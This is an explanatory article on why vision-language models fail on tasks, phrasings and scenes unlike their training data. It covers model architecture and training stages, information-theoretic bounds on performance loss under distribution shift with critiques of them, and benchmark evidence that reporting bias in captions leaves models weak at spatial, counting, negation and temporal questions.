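# Why vision-language models fail on tasks, phrasings and scenes unlike their training data

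## What a vision-language model learns from, and what counts as new to it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together. The most common kind takes an image and a written prompt and generates text, such as a description, an answer to a question or a transcription of a sign. Chat assistants that accept photographs are VLMs, and engineers also use VLMs to read documents, analyse medical images and operate computer screens. A VLM learns from examples, most of them images with some text attached, and it often fails when the task, the wording of the prompt or the picture differs from those examples. Judging what is new to a model therefore requires knowing what it was trained on.

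### The parts of the model

Most current VLMs join three components. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each small square of the image. A language model generates text by predicting the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. An adapter, a small trained layer between the two, maps the encoder's vectors into the space where the language model represents words.

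LLaVA, an early open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, has about the simplest adapter possible, a single matrix. If *Z* is the encoder's output for an image, the language model receives

*H* = *W* · *Z*

where *W* is the trained matrix and each vector in *H* has the same number of dimensions as a word embedding, the vector that stands for a word. The later LLaVA-1.5, a common subject of experiments, has a two-layer network in place of *W*, according to *StableLLaVA* (2023). From there on the language model handles picture and text alike. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the image vectors simply enter the context as any word embedding would, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains.

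*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and an adapter that pools each two-by-two block of patches into one vector. A photograph of 560 by 560 pixels yields 1,600 patches and then 400 vectors. Anything the language model outputs about the photograph must come from those 400 vectors or be a guess based on the text. A newer and more speculative design, which Shapourian and colleagues call "native", drops the separate encoder and trains one network on images and text together.

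### What each stage of training supplies

The parts of a vision-language model (VLM) are usually trained separately at first, with the language model learning from text alone. The vision encoder often comes from a contrastive model, which is also a VLM but doesn't generate text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known one, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for texts, and both produce vectors in a shared space. For each batch of *N* pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors align in direction) of the *N* true pairs and lowers it for the *N*² − *N* false ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 false texts as well as its own.

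Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict captions word by word. That model learned to recognise standard image categories three times more slowly than a cruder one that predicted the caption's words without their order, and the switch to matching whole texts with images brought a further fourfold gain in efficiency. The price is that CLIP can only score texts that somebody supplies. To classify a picture, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) set out in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, the user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a cup" for each candidate category, and the model converts the similarities into probabilities:

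*P*(category *c*) = exp(cos(*v*, *μ*<sub>c</sub>)/*τ*) / Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(cos(*v*, *μ*<sub>i</sub>)/*τ*)

Here *v* is the image's vector, *μ*<sub>c</sub> is the vector of the sentence for category *c*, and *τ* is a learned constant that controls how strongly the probability is concentrated on the best match. Attaching CLIP's image encoder to a language model removes the need for a list of candidates, because the combined model generates its own answer.

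The parts do not work together at first, because the language model was not trained on vectors of this sort. The caption alignment stage connects them. Liu and colleagues took 595,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and turned each into a one-turn exchange. A request to describe the image briefly, picked at random from a list, was the prompt, and the original caption was the answer. They trained only *W*, leaving the encoder and the language model unchanged. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of tutorial notes, states that "the only task is image captioning" at this stage. Recent models still use the stage on a much larger scale. In *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), it covers 150.3 billion tokens and still trains only the connecting layers.

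The next stage is visual instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples made of an image, an instruction and the desired answer. Such examples were scarce in 2023, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write them. The version they used accepted only text, so they gave it captions of each photograph and the coordinates of boxes around the objects. From these, GPT-4 wrote 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 examples of more complex reasoning. The conversations included questions about objects' locations and relative positions, so LLaVA was trained on some spatial questions, with answers that GPT-4 had worked out without the picture. This stage trained *W* and the language model and again left the encoder unchanged. For LLaVA-1.5, the set grew to 665,000 examples.

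Both stages of LLaVA's training maximise the same quantity, the probability of the reference answer given the image and the instruction:

*p*(answer | image, instruction) = ∏<sub>i</sub> *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | image, instruction, *x*<sub>1</sub> … *x*<sub>i−1</sub>)

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the answer's *i*-th token. Only the answer's tokens count towards the score. A fact that is plain in the image but makes no difference to any reference answer therefore earns the model nothing, and this matters a good deal for captions, which leave out most of what a picture contains.

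Recent models train on more varied data than earlier ones. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an alignment stage of 67 billion tokens (captions, visual knowledge and text recognition), after which all parts of the model train together on about a trillion tokens that include question answering and locating named objects. The team also had another model rewrite web captions to mention attributes and spatial layout. Later stages are, in order, fine-tuning on worked reasoning, imitation of stronger models, and reinforcement learning, in which the model's own answers receive scores. In *LoopVL* (2026), a dedicated spatial dataset supplies 3 billion of the 16.81 billion fine-tuning tokens, and the reinforcement learning in *VIVAS* (2026) includes practice at locating and detecting objects. The description "trained mostly on captions" therefore fits only an early stage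 of these models' training, and only new tests can show whether a failure that researchers measured on LLaVA in 2023 persists in them.

### In distribution and out of distribution

A training set is a sample from a distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs. Most machine learning assumes that a model will be used on inputs from the same distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls this the closed-world assumption. Inputs from the training distribution are in distribution (ID), and all others are out of distribution (OOD).

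An image can differ from a model's training data in two standard ways, which Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) define formally in *OODBench*. Under semantic shift, the test images belong to new categories, whose labels had probability zero during training. Under covariate shift, images from familiar categories look different. The distribution of images *P*(*x*) changes, while *P*(*y* | *x*), the distribution of labels *y* for a given image *x*, stays the same.

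*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates covariate and semantic shift with a self-driving car whose vision system was trained on sunny roads. Snow causes covariate shift because the cars ahead look different but are still cars, and the system should label them as cars. A deer stepping into the road introduces semantic shift if no training category covers deer, and the system should flag it as unknown instead of forcing it into a known category.

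These definitions come from work on classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and they fit VLMs awkwardly. Miyai and colleagues point out that the user supplies the list for CLIP, so "out of distribution" means "not among the categories the user named", regardless of what was in CLIP's training data. A generative VLM has no such list, and since developers seldom publish their training data, outsiders often cannot check whether an input is new to the model.

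Semantic and covariate shift, as defined for images and labels, do not describe a familiar photograph paired with an unfamiliar question. A classifier answers the same question about every image, so only the image can be unfamiliar. A generative VLM also receives a prompt, which can differ from the training data even when the image is ordinary. A visual shift is a change in the images, a text shift is a change in the prompts, and a joint shift is a change in both.

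### Three mismatches, with a cup and a plate

*Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how such models come to contradict their images, treats this gap as a cause of error. It calls the gap task discrepancy, classes it as an out-of-distribution (OOD) problem, and divides it into three mismatches. The task may differ from those in training, as when a model trained mainly on captions has to answer questions about spatial relationships. The user may phrase a request differently from the instructions in training. Or the image may combine objects in a way that the training images seldom did.

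Suppose a model that has gone through only caption alignment, such as LLaVA after its first stage, is shown a photograph of a kitchen table with a cup on the left and a plate on the right. A request to describe the picture briefly is similar to what it was trained on, and "a cup and a plate on a wooden table" would be a good answer. The answer does not mention left or right, and few captions do, because people tend not to write down what seems obvious or unneeded, a tendency called reporting bias.

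A user might instead give the model a new task by asking about the same photograph, "Which object is on the left?" The language model can process the question because it learned to follow written instructions before the encoder was attached. But it has not been trained to connect such a question with the image vectors, and the adapter has only been trained to pass on what helps predict captions. The model may produce a caption anyway, or it may name one of the two objects regardless of their positions.

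To test the effect of wording alone, we need a model already trained on the task. Suppose its developers fine-tune it on thousands of photographs, always with the question "Which object is on the left?", until it answers reliably. Then a user types, "Going from left to right, what comes first?" The photograph and the correct answer are the same. If accuracy falls across many such pairs of questions, the change in wording is the cause.

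To change only the scene, we keep the practised question and replace the photograph. The cup is still to the left of the plate, but it now stands upside down on a piano, and the plate leans against a stack of books. The training images contained plenty of cups, plates and pianos, though rarely together and perhaps never arranged like this.

Outside a designed experiment, the mismatches tend to occur together. The caption-trained model in the first variation faced a new task and new wording at once, because every instruction in its training had asked for a description. We couldn't tell from its failure alone which of the two was responsible. To separate them, we would need something like the fine-tuned model above, or a set of questions that differ in one respect at a time.

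Shu and colleagues offer no such separation. They assert their classification without testing it, citing one earlier paper for the first mismatch and nothing for the other two. The experiment in their survey compares three methods for reducing errors in LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, a benchmark that checks whether a model reports objects that are absent from the image. It does not vary the task, wording or scene against a known training set. It is also questionable that they place task discrepancy at the "inference level", apart from causes in the data and in the model, because the first mismatch is a fact about the training data that only becomes visible at inference. Adding enough left-right questions to the training set would remove it. The three mismatches are best read as plausible hypotheses that each need their own evidence.

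### What misalignment means for a VLM

Shu and colleagues call the resulting errors misalignment, meaning that the model's output diverges in meaning from the image. They distinguish errors about objects, attributes and relations. In an object error, the output mentions something that is not in the image. An attribute error gets the object right but a property of it wrong, and a relation error misstates how objects relate to one another or what they are doing. In the example of the cup and the plate, reporting a spoon is an object error, calling a white cup red is an attribute error, and putting the plate on the left is a relation error.

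This definition needs some widening to cover task discrepancy. If the user asks which object is on the left and the model accurately replies "a cup and a plate on a wooden table", the reply doesn't diverge from the image, but it doesn't answer the question. Misalignment should therefore also include output that fails to do what the user asked. This fits the survey's own description of a well-aligned model as one that reliably answers questions about what an image contains.

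Here, a VLM is misaligned if its output doesn't match the image and the request, which can be checked without knowing anything about the model's goals. This is much narrower than the sense common in discussions of AI risk, where the word often refers to a system that pursues a goal its developers did not want. A model that wrongly puts the plate on the left may simply have had no training signal that made left and right matter. A system with an unwanted goal might still describe every photograph correctly, so it would not count as misaligned in this sense.

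## How performance falls as inputs move away from the training data

Shu and colleagues' classification doesn't measure how much a test image or prompt differs from the training data, or how much performance will drop as a result. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for each and derives an upper limit on the performance loss for a shift of a given size. The paper then compares this limit with the losses measured on four LLaVA models.

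### The size of a shift

Let *P* be the distribution of the examples in visual instruction tuning and *Q* the distribution of the inputs that the model meets afterwards. To compare the two, Oh and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

*D*<sub>JS</sub>(*P*‖*Q*) = ½ *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*P*‖*M*) + ½ *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*Q*‖*M*), with *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

Here *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*P*‖*M*), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*P*/*M*) over samples from *P*. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a sample is drawn from *P* or *Q*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much information the sample gives, on average, about the result of the toss. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 2 if they do not overlap. All the figures below use natural logarithms, so log 2 is about 0.69.

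Every input has an image part, *X*<sub>v</sub>, and a text part, *X*<sub>t</sub>. In a visual shift, the divergence between training and test data is large for the images and close to zero for the prompts. A text shift is the reverse. In a joint shift, both divergences are large, and the pairing of prompts with images may also change.

A text shift can be a new task or a new wording, and the divergence computed on the raw prompts doesn't distinguish them. Suppose every training prompt is "Which object is on the left?" and every test prompt is "Going from left to right, what comes first?" The two sets have no prompt in common, so the divergence is log 2. It is also log 2 if every test prompt is "What colour is the cup?", which requires a different skill. The divergence reflects finer differences only if a text encoder first turns the prompts into vectors, and it then depends on which prompts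 that encoder places close together.

### Scoring the answers

Researchers often grade open-ended answers by win rate, the share of queries on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. The judge is usually another large language model, so a win rate comes without mathematical guarantees. Oh and colleagues wanted a score that they could prove theorems about, and they started from mutual information:

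*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

*H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the response, meaning its uncertainty before one knows the query. *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the query is known. A model that gives the same reply to every query has a mutual information of zero. Instruction tuning maximises an average log-probability that is a lower bound on the mutual information between queries and reference answers.

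Raw mutual information can't be compared across domains. Oh and colleagues imagine a model that scores 2.0 on general queries and 1.0 on medical ones, and point out that this doesn't make it half as good at medicine, because the medical answers may vary less. Suppose every medical question has a yes-or-no answer, and the two are equally common. A perfect model then scores log 2, or 0.69. Suppose the general questions have eight equally likely answers, and the model can only narrow them down to two and guess. It is wrong half the time but scores log 4, or 1.39.

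Effective mutual information (EMI) corrects for this by subtracting the mutual information between the queries and the correct answers:

EMI = *I*(*X*; *Y*<sub>θ</sub>) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *Y*<sub>θ</sub> is the model's response and *Y* the correct one. The perfect medical model now scores 0, and the general one scores 1.39 − 2.08 = −0.69. The loss from a shift is the effective mutual information difference (EMID), which is EMI on the training distribution minus EMI on the test distribution. A positive EMID means that the model does worse on the new inputs.

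EMI measures how strongly a model's answers depend on the queries, not whether they are correct. For example, a model might be asked to name the object on the left in a set of photographs where the cup is on the left half the time. If it always names the object on the right, its answers depend on the image exactly as much as correct answers would, so its EMI is 0, the same as a perfect model's. A model that guesses at random has an EMI of −0.69.

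Oh and colleagues partly close this gap with a theorem that links EMI to preference scores, a smooth substitute for win rate. If the model's answers to each query diverge from the correct distribution by at most *δ* on average, EMI and the preference score differ by at most *δ* + 4.4*δ*<sup>1/8</sup>. This condition excludes the model that confuses left and right, because its *δ* is large. But the bound is loose even for accurate models, since a *δ* of 0.01 still allows a difference of about 2.5.

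### The upper bound on the loss

The simpler of the two main theorems applies when three relationships are the same in training and in testing: which prompts go with a given image, which images go with a given prompt, and which answers are correct for a given pair. Under these assumptions,

EMID ≤ *Ĥ* · (√*D*<sub>JS</sub>(*P*<sub>v</sub>‖*Q*<sub>v</sub>) + √*D*<sub>JS</sub>(*P*<sub>t</sub>‖*Q*<sub>t</sub>)) + 8*Δ*<sup>1/4</sup>

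The two square roots measure the visual and text shifts, and each term doubles when its divergence quadruples. The factor *Ĥ* depends on how uncertain the answers are. It is the largest sum, over all inputs, of the entropy of the correct answers and the entropy of the model's answers. *Ĥ* appears because EMID includes the change in average answer entropy between *P* and *Q*. If a quantity always lies between zero and a maximum, its average can't differ much between two close distributions. The proof shows that the difference is at most proportional to the maximum times the square root of the divergence.

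The last term covers the model's own errors. *Δ* is the sum of two limits on the divergence between the model's responses and the correct ones, one for the training distribution and one for the test distribution. *Δ* compares only how often each response occurs overall. The model that swaps left and right outputs "cup" and "plate" as often as it should, so its *Δ* can be zero.

As an invented example, suppose the visual divergence is 0.09, the text divergence 0.01, *Ĥ* 4 and *Δ* 0.01. The shift terms come to 4 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 1.6, and the error term to 8 × 0.01<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 2.5. The bound is then about 4.1, and most of it comes from the error term, even though *Δ* is only 0.01. With no shift at all, the true EMID is exactly zero, but the error term is still about 2.5. Reducing the error term to 0.1 would require a *Δ* of about 0.000000024.

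*Ĥ* can also be much larger than 4. If an answer has 50 tokens with an average uncertainty of 1 each, its entropy is 50, and the same two divergences then give shift terms of at least 20. The theorem's upper bound can therefore be far above the actual loss.

The second theorem drops the three assumptions and adds a term to the upper bound for each relationship that changes. The bound rises if people ask different questions about the same kinds of pictures, if a familiar question comes with different pictures, or if the correct answer to the same image and prompt has changed, for instance because a new group of users expects longer replies. This version covers far more of what happens in practice, but Oh and colleagues tested only the simpler one.

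### Two weak points in the theory

The simpler theorem's assumptions rule out a purely visual shift, which Oh and colleagues present as a special case of the theorem. How often each prompt occurs and which images go with each prompt together determine how often each image occurs, so if the first two stay fixed, the images can't shift. The assumptions also force the visual and text divergences to be equal, so even the 0.09 and 0.01 in the example would need the general theorem and its extra penalties. An intermediate step of the proof avoids the problem by using a single divergence for image and prompt together, but it no longer separates the two kinds of shift.

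The error term has a more serious flaw. It relies on the lemma that the entropies of two distributions differ by at most 4*D*<sub>JS</sub><sup>1/4</sup>, however many outcomes are possible. This is false when there are very many possible outcomes, as there are with text. For example, a model might answer a set of questions that all have the same correct response, giving that response 90% of the time and otherwise picking at random from a trillion others. (A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word strings.) The divergence is about 0.036, so by the lemma the entropies should differ by at most 1.74, but they differ by 3.09. Adding more possible responses increases the difference without changing the divergence.

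The term 8*Δ*<sup>1/4</sup> therefore has no valid proof for free-form answers, and neither does the link to preference scores, which relies on the same lemma. The idea that a larger divergence allows a larger loss still holds, because the shift terms don't depend on the lemma when the correct answer to each input stays the same. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the bound for the model's internal vectors, to support a new tuning method. This version avoids the lemma by leaving the entropy differences in the formula, but it still assumes that the relationship between image vectors and text vectors stays fixed.

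### Sixty-one shifts on four LLaVA models

Oh and colleagues tested the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and its successor, LLaVA-NeXT. They used LLaVA-Bench COCO as in-distribution data because its 90 questions about everyday photographs resemble the models' instruction-tuning data. They then changed the images, the prompts or both.

The synthetic shifts come from adding defocus blur or a frost effect to the images, at three strengths each, and typing errors or synonyms to the prompts, at two strengths each. Counting the originals, there are seven versions of the images and five of the prompts, which make 35 combinations. One is the unchanged set, and the other 34 are shifts.

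The natural shifts used a second benchmark, LLaVA-Bench in-the-wild, split into three levels of difficulty by how far its examples lay from the in-distribution ones in an encoder's vector space. GPT-4 translated the prompts into German, Chinese, Korean, Greek, Arabic and Hindi. Counting the originals, there are four sets of images and seven languages, which give 27 shifts besides the original pairing. Across both groups, 42 of the 61 shifts change both the image and the prompt.

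All four models' win rates fell as either visual or text shifts grew more severe, and joint shifts lowered them more than either alone. Not all of this loss comes from unfamiliarity. Blur and frost remove detail, and even a model trained on thousands of blurred photographs would probably do worse on blurred photographs than on sharp ones. Translation is a cleaner test because a good translation keeps the content of the question. But a German prompt may be new to the instruction-tuning set and still be familiar to the language model from its earlier training on text, so it is unclear which training data should count.

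To calculate EMI, the team had to estimate mutual information from a limited number of examples. They turned each image into a vector with CLIP and each prompt and response into a vector with a multilingual text encoder, then averaged the image and prompt vectors to represent the query. They trained a small network to predict the response vector from the query vector. The estimate is the average log-probability the network assigns to true query-response pairs, minus the average over all possible pairs.

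EMI and win rate were moderately correlated. The table gives the rank correlation for each model. A value of 1 would mean that the shifts rank in the same order on both scores.

| Model | Synthetic shifts | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The correlations depend a good deal on how mutual information is estimated. On the natural shifts, Oh and colleagues tried four estimators with three ways of producing the vectors. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.91, and five of the 48 weren't statistically significant. The highest came from an encoder that processes image and prompt together, which raised the correlation for LLaVA-1.5 7B from 0.61 to 0.91. Averaging vectors from two unrelated encoders may therefore lose much of what EMI is supposed to measure.

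Win rate is also a questionable measure here. The judge, a version of GPT-4, received a caption or similar text description instead of the picture, and GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers. Captions seldom mention left and right, so the judge often could not check statements about position. Agreement between EMI and win rate is therefore weak evidence that either would detect a spatial error. EMI's practical advantage is speed. Scoring the four models' answers took 15 seconds, compared with 2,008 seconds with an LLM judge, although training the estimator took another 663 seconds.

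### Does the bound predict the loss?

Across all four models, EMID and its estimated upper bound had a correlation of 0.75 for synthetic shifts and 0.57 for natural ones. A linear fit to the bound therefore explains about 56% of the variation in EMID for synthetic shifts and 32% for natural ones. Other combinations of estimators gave correlations between 0.27 and 0.66 on the natural shifts. Some of the agreement may come from the error term, since both it and EMID use the model's responses. Leaving that term out, as a developer without reference answers would have to, weakened the correlation, but it stayed moderate.

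These figures can't show that the inequality holds. The team estimated the divergences with a method from *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo, 2023), which proves that the quantity the method estimates is never larger than the true Jensen-Shannon divergence. The plotted "upper bound" may therefore lie below the real one. The estimates also depend on what information the encoders preserve. If two sets of images differ only in a way that CLIP's vectors don't reflect, the measured shift will be close to zero, even if the difference matters a lot to the user.

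The number of data points also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. There are 136 for the synthetic shifts and 108 for the natural ones, but they all come from four closely related models and different combinations of a handful of image changes, prompt changes and languages. The reported significance levels treat the points as independent. A broadly trained model such as Qwen3-VL might lose less performance, or lose it on different inputs, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

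Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test shifts involving spurious correlations. If most cups in the training images stand on tables, a model may learn to report a cup whenever it detects a table. It would then do well until an image showed a table without a cup, or a cup on a piano. Blurring every photograph doesn't change which objects appear together. The general theorem may cover such shifts, but only experiments on these pairings can show whether it is useful for them. OODBench, from Lin and colleagues, tests familiar objects in unfamiliar scenes.

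In the experiments on these LLaVA models, larger measured shifts tended to go with larger losses. A developer could reasonably use the divergences to decide which new inputs to test first, but it would be a mistake to use the bound as a safety guarantee.

### Later tests and a rival bound

EMI's correlation with win rate has not carried over well to language models that play a character in conversation. In *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eleven such models on dialogues between English-speaking users and real people such as historical figures. They then tested the models on eleven shifts, including users of other languages, fictional characters and recombined dialogues. Across the 121 combinations of model and shift, plain EMI and EMID correlated only weakly with scores from a panel of LLM judges.

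The researchers attribute this to the input, which combines a user profile, a character description and a conversation, and makes the probability of a response hard to estimate. They trained a second model to write out how these parts bear on the reply, and added its text to the input. The revised scores correlated strongly with the judges' verdicts. This is encouraging for the general approach, but the original estimator can't be moved to a new setting without changes. The models had no images to process, so the result doesn't overturn the findings on LLaVA. The researchers' version of the bound keeps the 8*Δ*<sup>1/4</sup> term, and they concede that the bound is "not quite tight in theory".

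*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) derives a limit on what multimodal models can do in a different way. Its bound depends on how far the internal vectors reaching the decoder are from those it is suited to, and on how sharply the decoder's scores change with its input. One multiplier in the formula is around *e*<sup>150</sup>, which makes the bound useless in practice. Restricting the calculation to the region the vectors actually occupy reduces the multiplier to around *e*<sup>7</sup>, or about 1,100. The bound is tightest for moderate mismatches. For larger ones, it can correctly predict that the model will lose information, but not how much will remain.

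## Why models trained on captions fail at spatial questions

Even billions of captions contain few examples of left and right. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) traces this shortage to reporting bias, which researchers first studied in plain text. The phrase "people murder" appears more often than "people breathe" because everybody already knows that people breathe. A language model that treated how often an activity is mentioned as how often it happens would overestimate murder relative to breathing. Captions have similar gaps, and Kamath and colleagues use a theory of conversation to predict where they occur.

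### Why people write "a cat and a dog"

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation works because speakers cooperate, and he described their cooperation in four maxims. Under the maxim of Quantity, speakers give as much information as is needed and no more. Under Quality, they say only what they believe and have evidence for. Under Relation, they say what is relevant, and under Manner, they are clear and brief.

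If a photograph shows a cat to the left of a dog, most people would write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog". The longer caption gives a detail that nobody asked for, which violates the maxim of Quantity, and readers may wonder why the position matters. It also violates Manner, because "left" could mean the viewer's left or the dog's. Kamath and colleagues add that it violates Quality by giving one animal undue importance. That claim seems weak, since the caption is true, but the argument holds without it.

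People mention position when one object is a natural landmark for the other. They tend to locate the smaller, more movable object relative to the larger one, so "a poster above a bed" is more likely than "a bed under a poster". A cat and a dog, or a cup and a plate, are too alike for either to serve as a landmark. Speakers then avoid spatial words unless the conversation gives them a reason to use them, such as somebody asking which of the two animals is new. Linguists call such a question the question under discussion, and a person captioning a photograph for strangers usually doesn't have one to answer.

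The same reasoning predicts three other omissions. "A group of cats" takes less effort to write than "six cats" and serves most readers as well, so counts are rare. Negations are rarer still, because someone captioning a picture of a cat and a dog has no reason to write "there are no parrots". People also leave out what happened before the picture or will happen after it. If a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to mention that the ball will come down, and the writer has no evidence for less obvious predictions.

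### How often the missing words occur

To test these predictions, Kamath and colleagues searched the text of four datasets. LAION-2B contains about two billion web images with their alt-text, the description a web page attaches to an image. COCO contains photographs captioned by paid annotators. The other two are the complete training sets of LLaVA-1.5 and of Molmo, an open VLM from the Allen Institute for AI.

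The researchers searched for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" to find spatial language; numbers from two to ten, as words or digits, to find counting; "not" and "n't" to find negation; and "before" and "after" to find relations in time. Some matches, such as "right of way" and "jeans under $25", don't describe spatial relations, so the researchers read 100 matches of each type in each collection and estimated how many described something visible in the image. The table gives the estimated percentage of texts with a genuine use, followed in brackets by the percentage with any match.

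| Collection | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Before/after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 (0.3) | 1.7 (8.8) | 0.1 (0.8) | 0.2 (0.9) |
| COCO | 3.7 (3.7) | 10.4 (10.8) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 (5.8) | 6.0 (12.4) | 1.4 (5.2) | 0.6 (1.7) |
| Molmo | 2.2 (3.3) | 16.8 (28.8) | 3.2 (6.0) | 0.3 (2.9) |

The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions, while an estimated 0.1% make genuine use of any of the four spatial phrases. That estimate doesn't cover all spatial language. The list has no "behind" or "next to", and the researchers dropped "on" because in LAION it mostly appears in phrases such as "on sale". The estimate is best read as the frequency of the relations in their spatial test.

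Kamath and colleagues argue that some words are harder to learn than others, which could explain why models fail to learn "left of" even though 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million examples. The word "black" describes roughly the same colour in shoes and in a horse, but the scene before a game looks nothing like the scene before an exam. Their argument fits "before" better than "left of", because "left of" describes the same arrangement whatever the objects are.

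Their other explanation, which concerns contrastive training, fits spatial words better. If only one caption in a training batch mentions both a cat and a dog, those two words are enough to match it with its image, so the model can ignore "left of" without doing worse in training. As a result, even two million examples can fail to teach it what spatial words mean.

LLaVA-1.5's data has a different problem. GPT-4 wrote much of the text, and many of the matches that the researchers rejected were false statements about the image, such as "left of" where the object was on the right. The 4.7% excludes these errors, but the model still trained on them.

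### Four tests and their results

A model may have a skill even if the words that describe it are rare in the training data, so Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks to test for it. In each, the model has to match an image with the right caption or number.

The spatial test uses 412 photographs from the What'sUp benchmark, each showing two household objects. One object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of the other, and the model chooses among four captions, so guessing gives 25%. The counting test has 507 images of two to ten objects, and guessing gives 11.1%. For the negation test, the researchers cropped 800 objects out of larger pictures and wrote four captions for each, in the form "a photo of a shirt that is not red". Only one caption is correct, because the other three deny something true of the object, so guessing again gives 25%. The temporal test has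 200 images, each with one caption that places it before an event and another that places it after, so guessing gives 50%.

Generative models received all the options in the prompt, except in the counting test, where they did better when they gave a number instead. Pairs of expert annotators provided the human estimate, which is 100% on every test.

| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Before/after |
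|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (small) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (large) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
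| Chance | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

OpenCLIP models, open versions of CLIP trained only on LAION, score close to chance on the spatial and temporal tests and well below chance on negation. A model that ignored the word "not" would produce this negation result, because it would pick the caption whose attribute best fits the object, and three of the four captions wrongly deny an attribute that the object has. Kamath and colleagues checked this and found that CLIP's negation score is about 100 minus its score for recognising the attributes themselves.

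Contrastive models score highest on counting, which is also the most common of the four skills in LAION. But the counting test images originally came from LAION too, so OpenCLIP may have trained on some of them. Within the tests, models count small numbers better than large ones and handle "on" and "under" better than "left" and "right". In both cases, they do better with the words annotators use more often.

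Among the generative models, more spatial language in the training data doesn't always go with a higher score. LLaVA-1.5's data contains about twice as much spatial language as Molmo's, yet the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scores 37.6% on the spatial test and the Molmo model in the table scores 87.6%. Part of the reason may be that Molmo's training also includes object coordinates, which a word search doesn't count, and that some of the spatial statements in LLaVA's data are false. The frequency of a few phrases in the training data is therefore at best a rough guide to what a model could have learned.

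Spatial accuracy also depends on model size. With the same training examples, LLaVA-1.5 scores 37.6% on the spatial test with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 61.7% with a 13-billion-parameter one. On the other three tests, the larger model scores at most two points higher, and on negation it scores five points lower.

### More captions of the same kind

Developers have often improved VLMs by making them larger and training them on more data. To find out whether this would eventually make up for reporting bias, Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models. The models differ in size, number of image-text pairs in the training set (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and number of examples processed during training (3, 13 or 34 billion). They plotted each model's error rate against the computing power used to train it.

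As computing power grows, the error falls steeply on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising what an image shows, but doesn't fall at all on the spatial and temporal tests. The negation error drops very slightly and stays around 87%. Counting improves, but so slowly that the researchers expect reaching human performance to take several orders of magnitude more computing power. They found the same trends when they varied model size and the amount of data separately.

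The extrapolation to human level deserves some caution. Researchers usually fit such trends with a power law, which approaches zero error but never reaches it, so no model on the curve can match a human score of 100%. The flat spatial and temporal results are more informative because they don't depend on extrapolation.

Kamath and colleagues describe this as proof that scale alone cannot overcome reporting bias, but the experiment does not establish that, because all 32 models trained on LAION with a contrastive objective. Others have blamed the objective, since it rarely forces a model to distinguish captions that name the same objects in different arrangements. We would expect a flat line if the data lacks spatial language, but also if the objective lets the model ignore the spatial language that is there. Separating the two explanations would require training models on the same captions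 with different objectives.

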